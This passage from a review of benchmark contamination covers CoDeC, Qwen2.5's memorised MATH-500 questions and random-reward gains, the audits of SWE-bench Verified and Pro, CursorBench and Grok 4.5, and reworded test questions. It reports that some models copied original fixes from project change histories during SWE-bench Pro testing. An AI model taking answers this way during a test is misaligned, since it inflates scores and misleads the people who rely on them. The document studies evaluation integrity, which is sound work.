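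If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little new information and may disrupt its recall of the text. The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts whose probability falls when the example is added. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as unclear.

In its main test, CoDeC separated datasets seen in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for a method based on loss alone. But the seen datasets were large collections such as Wikipedia and arXiv papers, while the unseen ones were newer benchmarks, recent books, news and private files. Telling these two groups apart is easier than telling whether a model trained on a benchmark's test questions or only on similar ones.

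Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. When they trained a model on some MMLU questions, the score also became very high for MMLU questions the model had not seen. Training on paraphrases had a similar effect. CoDeC can therefore help find reworded copies that string matching misses, but its score also rises when a model is familiar with the type of text.

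Zarzecki and colleagues tested how much this matters in an audit. They used four parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text, each of which has a training portion and a held-out portion. CoDeC, one of the three detection methods they studied, reported contamination for both portions of every part in all four model sizes, so half of its 32 verdicts were wrong. They also tested CoDeC on OLMo 2 models that had trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on its test questions. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it reported contamination for the test questions but not for the training questions, so both verdicts were wrong. Across all three methods, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

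CoDeC also has problems with particular models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scores over 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat makes it poor at predicting ordinary text. Very large models tend to score low, which Zawalski and colleagues interpret as a sign that they rely less on memory. But Hubble's larger models memorised more than its smaller ones when trained on the same number of copies, so CoDeC may miss more in large models.

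Both teams find CoDeC most informative for comparing several models on one dataset and looking for outliers. Researchers also use it to check whether benchmarks have leaked at all. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, audits its test datasets this way before comparing reasoning methods. However, a low score is weak evidence that a benchmark has not leaked, since the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored below 60% on GSM8K questions they had trained on.

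## Qwen2.5 and MATH-500: recalled questions and gains from random rewards

A model's score on a mathematics benchmark can rise sharply after training with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's small open model for mathematics. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Training with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewards for a common wrong answer added 24.1, and rewards assigned by coin toss added 21.4. Models from other families gained little or got worse. In *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the score of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 32.5% to 26.8% after training with random rewards.

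In this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to each practice problem. A program compares their final answers with the known one and gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. GRPO, the method in most of these experiments, measures how far each reward is from the average for that problem:

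advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If a coin flip sets each reward instead, training is as likely to discourage a correct solution as to encourage it. Random rewards contain no information about the right answers, so whatever raised Qwen's score must already have been in the model. It could have been memorised test questions, unused mathematical ability, or a better way of presenting answers.

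### Finishing a question from its first 60%

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, then checked whether each model completed the question exactly and whether the text it produced contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B.

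In one example, the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B continued with the benchmark's question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors.

The researchers repeated the test on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions completed exactly on several benchmarks. AMC is another American school competition.

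| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 17.8 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 4.8 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Models can complete text that was not in their training data. The AIME 2025 questions did not exist when these models were trained, yet given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 exactly, and Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B completed 3 each. One likely reason is that many AIME questions end with a standard request, such as to find m + n for a fraction m/n in lowest terms. A completion rate of 10% to 17% on such questions is therefore not evidence that a model saw them in training.

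When shown 60% of each AIME 2025 question, all three models had a completion rate of zero. With only 30 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with LiveMathBench's 100 questions it could be about 3%. MATH-500 questions may also be easier to guess than newer ones. But these factors are far from enough to explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500, so it must have memorised many of the questions.

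The results for answers are harder to interpret. Llama3.1-8B got only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 questions right in this setup, so its 2.4% on the shortened ones is almost no evidence about memory. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had further training to follow instructions, is a better comparison, with 43.6% correct on the complete questions and 15.0% on the shortened ones. LiveMathBench has a similar problem, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of its complete questions, so its score could not fall much when the questions were shortened.

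### Recalled questions and recalled answers

A model that recalls the missing part of a question can solve the problem without having stored the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of the complete MATH-500 questions correctly. If it did equally well on the 54.6% of shortened questions that it completed exactly, and got the rest wrong, it would score about 39% on the shortened questions. It scored 53.6%. This gap does not prove that the model had stored answers, because the recalled questions may have been easier than average, and a completion with a few changed words can still pose the same problem.

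On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of 30 problems when given the whole question, and also 4 when given only the first 40%. Of the 83 AMC problems, it solved 44 with the whole question and 36 with the first 40%, although it completed only 30 of the shortened questions exactly. If the model had recalled each question and then solved it afresh, its scores should have fallen further when the questions were shortened. It had probably also stored solutions or answers to some of the problems.

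Later training can also hide memorised text from a completion test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Alibaba's newer Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, but Qwen3-14B, the version trained further for chat, completed only 7.4%. Both scored 74.0% when given the complete questions. The chat version may have retained much of the text but become less likely to continue an unfinished question.

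### Training on new arithmetic problems

To test whether random rewards work on questions a model hasn't memorised, Wu, Zhang and colleagues built the RandomCalculation dataset. A program generates its problems by combining whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to calculate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of 5 or 10 steps and tested it on 300 others.

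Many answers are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which the model hardly ever gets exactly right. The researchers therefore gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − ½ × (absolute error, at most 1) − ½ × (relative error, at most 1)

An answer that misses this value by 0.5 receives a reward of about 0.75. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better in one attempt than the original model did in its best of 16. With random rewards, training was unstable and did not reliably improve the model. When the researchers reversed the correct rewards, performance collapsed.

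Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if Qwen's mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards should also have helped on new problems. However, the new problems in RandomCalculation differ from those in MATH-500 in more than whether they had leaked. A long calculation requires accuracy at every step, while a competition problem mainly requires finding a method. Qwen may have good habits for competition problems that random rewards can strengthen, but no comparable habit for ten-step arithmetic. Random rewards might therefore still help with new competition problems, even though they did not help on RandomCalculation.

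A better control would use new problems that closely resemble the old ones, but MATH-500 had no such set in this dispute. GSM8K got one in 2024, when a team led by the company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models of the time scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest showed little or no drop.

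The closest substitute is a comparison between two AIME exams. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, every reward that did not use the correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, but each exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

### The habit of reasoning in code

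Shao and colleagues instead attributed the gains from random rewards to the model writing Python code more often, since its answers with code were more accurate. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 35.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%.

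To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. They also tried rewarding only answers without Python. Rewards for putting the final answer in a box, which had previously added 13.8 points, then stopped helping. But rewards for wrong answers still helped as much on MATH-500 as before, so code cannot be the whole explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers with code were less accurate, and most of the gain from training came from problems on which the model stopped using code.

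Qwen2.5-Math-7B also reportedly stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, so it must have had a method for solving them as well as any stored answers.

The prompt format also affects the score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the official chat format and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8% by training it with random rewards. Most of that gain could therefore have come from adapting to the prompt format.

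But neither code nor format rules out memorisation. The 72.2% may include memorised answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found Python code in correct answers to shortened questions, and the model may have learned some of these solutions, including the code, from its training data.

### How random rewards could have a direction

Both teams attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% above or below its old value. With random rewards, clipping tends to push the probability back towards its old value once it has passed either limit.

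For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. It can only pass the lower limit, 68%, so clipping can raise its probability but never lower it. A token at 50% can pass either limit, 40% or 60%, so clipping doesn't favour one direction. Training therefore strengthens what the model already does with high probability. Shao and colleagues take this to be mainly reasoning in code, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues take it to be reciting memorised answers.

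Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. In their runs with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was small compared with the rest of the update. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without clipping, though some of their unclipped runs also improved by chance. The two teams used different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to the prompt.

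### Gains on questions that had not leaked

Wu, Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that contamination is not the only cause of gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with random rewards and tested it on a part of the benchmark KOR-Bench that asks models to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Its score rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, compared with 82.4% after training with correct rewards. When given 80% of each question, the model completed none exactly, so there was no sign that it had memorised them.

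Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that random rewards help when a model can already solve many of the problems within several attempts. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, since rewarding format alone added 10 points. Neither explanation requires leaked questions. This makes a random-reward gain on MATH-500 weaker evidence of memorised answers, but does not affect the evidence from completion tests.

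Chen and colleagues found gains in a version of Llama trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In one run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training broke down. They take this as evidence that the effect is not limited to contaminated Qwen models. However, they also report that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation could still explain the gains.

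One proposed explanation is that stronger models gain more because more of their solutions are correct, which leaves fewer wrong ones for random rewards to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this idea with two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the stage of training on mostly web text and one from a later stage with more selected and task-focused data. Both trained on exactly the same solutions with the same random rewards, but the results differed. The number of correct solutions rewarded was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. Something the checkpoints had learned earlier must have mattered, which could be a skill, a habit or memorised text.

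Some developers already use random rewards to check for contamination. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a newer open model in the same series gained nothing from random rewards. Its developers interpret this as a sign that they had removed the test questions from its training data. This is weak evidence, because a contaminated model may not gain either. Chen and colleagues saw no comparable improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the 7-billion-parameter model, although they consider it potentially contaminated.

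By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their abstract to say that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements." They still attribute these gains to habits from earlier training, and their main example is reasoning in code.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with misleading rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. During training with rewards for wrong answers, Qwen's perplexity fell for the answers to MATH-500 questions but rose for the questions and answers together. Both measures rose in Llama, and both stayed high in Qwen on LiveMathBench.

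The researchers then copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. From this and other tests, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of memorised answers and that later layers adapt to that signal. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Similar changes had no effect on LiveMathBench accuracy.

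But the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the extra training and right afterwards, rather than by finding it in the training data. A question that the model newly solved by switching to code or learning the prompt format would also count. Which questions count also depends on how they tested the model, since the original model got 78% of the same set right in the experiment with layers 18 to 20.

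Yan and colleagues also built a detector for the suspected shortcut and weakened the shortcut only where the detector responded. The detector responded to 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of them wrong again, which lowers the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. It responded to none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. This is good evidence that some of the new correct answers depended on a mechanism that the model did not use for newer questions. But the other 109 answers stayed correct, either because they had another cause or because the intervention missed part of the memory.

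### The closed training data and the missing clean score

The completion tests show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stored the wording of many MATH-500 questions, so its training data must have contained those questions or very close copies. The results on shortened questions make it likely that the model stored some answers too. Alibaba has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check how many copies it contained or whether they included solutions.

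Outsiders also cannot tell how the questions got into the training data, because several routes could produce the same completions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point to public code repositories that contain benchmark problems with their official solutions. The problems could also have come from websites about the original competitions. According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-Math lists MATH among the sources for its synthetic training data and acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

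The clean score is also unknown. The model scored 72.2% without the chat format. If it would have solved every recalled question anyway, that is its clean score. If it answered every recalled question correctly, but only because it had memorised them, its clean score is 72.2 − 54.6 = 17.6%. If it answered every recalled question correctly but those questions were of average difficulty, the inflation formula gives about 39%.

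The clean score could be even lower if the model had stored some questions too weakly to complete them. The gain from random rewards does not narrow this range, because it is measured against the model's own earlier version rather than a model that never saw the questions.

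## SWE-bench Verified: recalled bug fixes and the retirement of a benchmark

The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions came from outsiders who could not see its training data. In February 2026, OpenAI reported similar signs in its own model GPT-5.2 and in two competitors' models. All three could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark 18 months after publishing it and advised other developers to do the same.

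### Five hundred bugs with public fixes

The tasks come from SWE-bench, which researchers built in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue (a bug report or request) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, and shows whether the patch broke something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

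The projects' developers wrote the tests to check the fix they had chosen, so some tests reject other fixes that work equally well. OpenAI therefore had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It discarded roughly two thirds of these tasks because at least one reviewer saw a serious fault, and picked 500 of the rest.

The solutions are public because the projects are open source. The issue, the fix and the tests are all on GitHub, later versions of the software contain the corrected code, and release notes describe what changed. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half the tasks come from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models were probably contaminated.

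Each test question is the text of a GitHub issue, so a model that trained on the issue's page has trained on the question word for word, often with the answer next to it, even if the benchmark's own file was not in its training data. Angulo and colleagues' rule gives a different answer here, because the pages were public before the benchmark existed and keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented the exposure.

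### How OpenAI tested for recalled fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that company staff had judged almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, tests and original fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each answer or write the first words of the other model's reply.

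After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then read the examples they published.

In one of them, Django's login function searched the database even when it had no username to look for. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue's title, which mentioned the missing username. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and proposed that the function stop early if either the username or the password was missing, which is the exact condition in the original fix. The hint had not mentioned passwords, so the password check is better evidence of memory than the rest of the answer.

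OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix, but the model recalled the condition and put it in the wrong place. Some websites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address. The original fix looks for that identifier first and stops only if it finds nothing. GPT-5.2's version stops before looking, so it could reject users who entered the right details.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, including a comment. But these were the lines that the fix deleted. They were in Astropy's published code before the fix, and they are in the code given to a model that takes the test. So the quotation shows that Opus had memorised some of Astropy's source code, but is much weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.

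Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID, made up of a project name and a number. It correctly described the bug, a username check that accepted a line break at the end of a name, and gave the right fix in both places. Nobody could identify the bug from the ID alone, although a good programmer could work out the fix once told what the bug was. Of the three examples, this is the best evidence that a model had trained on the task or its GitHub page.

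Models can complete text they never trained on, so an audit like this needs a comparison with tasks they cannot have seen. OpenAI did not report one. It also chose its examples from up to 22,500 answers (500 tasks, three models and 15 turns). Liang and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that models in their study gave the right file paths for up to 76% of benchmark tasks and up to 53% of tasks from elsewhere. But reviewers had chosen the benchmark's issues partly because they were clearly described, so *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that the gap may reflect clearer issues instead of memorisation.

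### A parameter from the release notes

The tests for another Django task require a function to accept a new named option, or parameter, called `edit_only`. The issue does not ask for a parameter with this name. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the code was from the development of version 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet, and then wrote the feature. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model knew Django's release notes.

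There is a good case for calling this leakage. A programmer who read the issue on the day it appeared could not have known what Django's developers would later name the parameter. Most would have chosen another name and failed, even if their code was otherwise good. GPT-5.2 had learned the name from text written after the fix. A benchmark score is supposed to help predict how well a model will fix new bugs, which have no release notes for it to recall.

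It could also be called competence, since knowing a public programming library is much like knowing the chemical symbol for tungsten. Release notes are ordinary reference material, and a programmer who knows Django well today knows `edit_only` and would sensibly use that name when adding the feature to an older version. GPT-5.2 also still had to write the code.

Release notes alone do not contaminate this task, since they contain neither the issue nor the tests. GPT-5.2 may also have seen the issue and tests, but its reasoning does not show that it did. The defence is therefore a good answer to the charge that the model had seen the test. It does not make the score valid, because the model passed using a detail it would not have had for a new bug.

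### Tests that reject correct fixes

The required name is also a fault in the test, and OpenAI found many such faults. It examined the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required solutions to match details of the original fix. The tests for one task from the code checker Pylint fail any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. The other seven had various problems.

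The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks were flawed. OpenAI's number is higher even though it covers only tasks that o3 found hard.

Passing a flawed task is much better evidence of memory than passing an ordinary one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a pass is with memory than without:

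odds of memory after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with memory / chance of passing without it)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model has memorised the crucial detail of a task. If the tests require a name that the task description doesn't give, the model might pass 90% of the time with memorisation and 2% without. A pass then raises the odds to about 11 to 1, or a 92% chance. On an ordinary task that the model passes 95% of the time with memorisation and 90% without, a pass raises the chance only to 21%.

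The 2% is an assumption, and for some tasks it is probably too low. Function names often follow a project's naming conventions, and OpenAI accepts that some models might guess `get_annotation`. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without recall, a model that recalled nothing could score at most 83.6%. Two months after the audit, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which leaves about 30 failures. Even if every failure was on a flawed task, the model passed more than 50 of the 82. Either it recalled details for many of them, or many were easier to guess than the reviewers thought.

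### Why the audit gives no inflation figure

The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If it solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. The best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which helps explain why OpenAI no longer trusted such small improvements.

But the true inflation could be more or less than 6.2 points. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the details in those tasks, and memory may have helped it on other tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Even if a model recalls a fix after 15 turns of prompting, it may not use the fix when it works on the task, and may not need it if the bug is easy.

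The flawed tests make the clean score even harder to interpret. A model that writes a working fix fails if it uses a different name from the one the tests expect, so the tests understate its ability. If the same model remembers the expected name, it passes. Memory has then raised its score, but the new score is closer to what fair tests would have given, because the model could have fixed the bug anyway.

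OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark. The published evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that exposure could explain differences of a few points between leading models, and the scores alone do not show whether it does. That uncertainty is still enough reason to retire a benchmark.

*BenchChecker* (2026) identifies tasks that were probably in a model's training data and recalculates scores without them. The scores of the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would take a score of 80% to about 71%. On tasks that take a programmer one to four hours, every system's score fell by more than 20%, though there are only about 42 such tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the method depends on assumptions about training cutoffs and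 about whether fixes were still in the code when developers collected it. The fall in scores also doesn't show how the systems would have done on the excluded tasks if they hadn't seen them in training.

### Comparing patches with the original fix

Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench scores but screened the solutions for memorisation. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. Signs of memorisation included identical code where other approaches were possible and distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic told the model to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. A simpler program also looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic removed the task for all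 of them.

The table shows the scores before this filter, in percent. SWE-bench Multilingual covers other programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks.

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 80.8 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3 | 77.8 | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 53.4 | 24.4 |

At Anthropic's usual threshold, a memorisation probability of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the new model's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. The new model stayed well ahead at other thresholds and had also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

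This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, but it does not give either model's clean score. If both had memorised the same details and the filter missed them, both scores would be too high and the lead could still look right. Anthropic also found that the older models did worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both. The company accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder fixes, which raise a score most.

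In one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution before it seemed to recall the original fix. Its final patch contained the same helper functions as that fix. The screen would correctly flag this as memorisation, but memory probably did not raise the model's score, because the model apparently already had a solution.

Comparing patches can also miss recall that raised the score. Every patch that passes the Django task must contain `edit_only`, so finding the name in a patch does not show whether the model remembered it or guessed it. Very short fixes have a similar problem, since two programmers may well write the same one.

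*SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for other kinds of programming work, reports that Anthropic also screened Claude Opus 4.7's SWE-bench results. The paper itself compares successful patches with the original ones on tasks that involve reorganising code and writing tests. The successful patches were far less similar to the originals than copies would be. This means models didn't usually succeed by reciting whole patches, though smaller hints from memory could still have helped.

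### SWE-bench Pro after the switch

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit was about faulty tests and descriptions and did not measure contamination.

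Some models had also copied solutions during the test. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because models took fixes from the projects' change histories. A model can copy a fix this way without having memorised it, even if the fix was not in its training data.

Copying is easier to measure than memory because testers can block copying but have no similar way to turn off a model's memory. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leading model that copied original fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. So the model had copied fixes on 48% of the benchmark's tasks, but copying added about 16 percentage points to its score. Some of the 114 losses may be chance differences between runs, and the model may have remembered some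 of the 237 fixes.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. The new version has 642 tasks, and the model has no internet access or change history to search. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). The researchers state that their precautions do not prevent memorisation, because the original fixes are older than the models they tested.

The repairs offer some evidence about memory. For 18 of 27 tasks whose descriptions the researchers corrected, every system they tried had failed on the old version. Once the descriptions stated the missing requirements, all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18. If the systems had remembered those requirements, some should have passed before. But the researchers found faulty tasks partly by looking at failures, so tasks that models passed from memory were less likely to be among the 27.

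Better descriptions also make a pass much weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model no longer needs to remember the required name once the description states it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every ranking should come with its audit results, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Selecting tasks by date would not produce such a subset for SWE-bench Pro, since all the public fixes predate the models.

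### CursorBench and the codebase in Grok 4.5's training data

With SWE-bench Verified, outsiders could see signs of memorisation but not the training data. In July 2026 Cursor, a programming-tool company that runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, disclosed the opposite situation. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the benchmark's tasks come from Cursor engineers' real work with AI agents. Each task pairs an engineer's request with the resulting code. Many involve Cursor's private code, which lowers the risk that a model has seen them in training.

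Grok 4.5 was an exception. Cursor trained the model jointly with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, which had acquired Cursor by the time of the launch, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. It said that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, that "the exact impact is unclear", and that it had therefore left out the score. It also removed the snapshot from the training data for future models. However, a caption on another Cursor page listed CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results.

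The snapshot probably contained the solutions to any tasks that Cursor's engineers had finished before it was taken. For later tasks, it contained at most the starting code, which the model receives in the test anyway, though a model trained on the codebase might still find its way around more quickly. The engineers' requests may not have been in the code, but Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data from its product, including developers' exchanges with agents, and did not say whether this data included its own engineers' sessions.

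Exposure to the codebase is therefore certain, exposure to particular solutions is likely, and how much the model memorised is unknown. Cursor could have estimated the effect by dividing the tasks into those its engineers finished before the snapshot and those they finished after it:

extra gain on older tasks = (Grok 4.5's score on older tasks − its score on newer ones) − (the same difference for models without the snapshot)

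If Grok 4.5 scored 60% on the older tasks and 50% on the newer ones, while other models averaged 55% and 52%, its extra gain on the older tasks would be 7 points. Subtracting the other models' 3-point gap from Grok's 10-point gap allows for the possibility that the older tasks are easier. The estimate would miss any general advantage from knowing the codebase, because that would help with both groups.

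A legitimate score on a private benchmark can also look suspicious. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story and therefore not a neutral source, Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt recalls wondering whether Claude Fable 5 was cheating when it scored 72.9% on CursorBench. His team read the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks and decided that it was solving them. Reading the reasoning can expose a model that looks up an answer or, like GPT-5.2, mentions what it remembers. It is less likely to reveal memorised information that the model uses but doesn't mention.

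Cursor has since added new kinds of tasks to CursorBench. Its current ranking includes Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 but not Grok 4.5. Even if Cursor published a score for Grok 4.5, comparing it with the scores of the other two would not isolate the effect of the snapshot, because both the models and the tasks have changed.

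## Olmo 3: reworded test questions that string matching misses

Developers who search their own training data can still miss a test question that appears there in different words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much training on such questions can raise a score. They had a language model reword the test questions of GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval (164 short Python tasks) and try again whenever an overlap search still matched the result to the original. In a GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, which lay 16 eggs per day, the rewording changed "lay" to "produce" but kept the quantities and the answer the same.

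Yang and colleagues then trained open models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. CodeLlama 13B, a related programming model, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. Training on Chinese translations raised scores nearly as much, to 80.9% on MMLU. In a trial on three MMLU subjects, a 10-gram search found none of the reworded questions.

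Yang and colleagues' models trained on the reworded MMLU test set 16 times, and an accidental leak is unlikely to be this concentrated. In Hubble, paraphrased MMLU questions scattered through ordinary training text did not raise scores on the originals. Results are also mixed when questions are reworded after training, although Singh found in LeakScale that the score gain remained. Yang and colleagues tested only questions whose reworded versions the models had trained on, so they could not tell whether the training had changed answers to other questions.

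Yang and colleagues also looked for reworded questions in real datasets. Of MATH's 5,000 test problems, 79 had a reworded version in MATH's own training set. One test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training version asks how many are divisible by 11. GSM8K has pairs that differ only in names and numbers, and they left open whether those should count as contamination.

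### Searching by meaning

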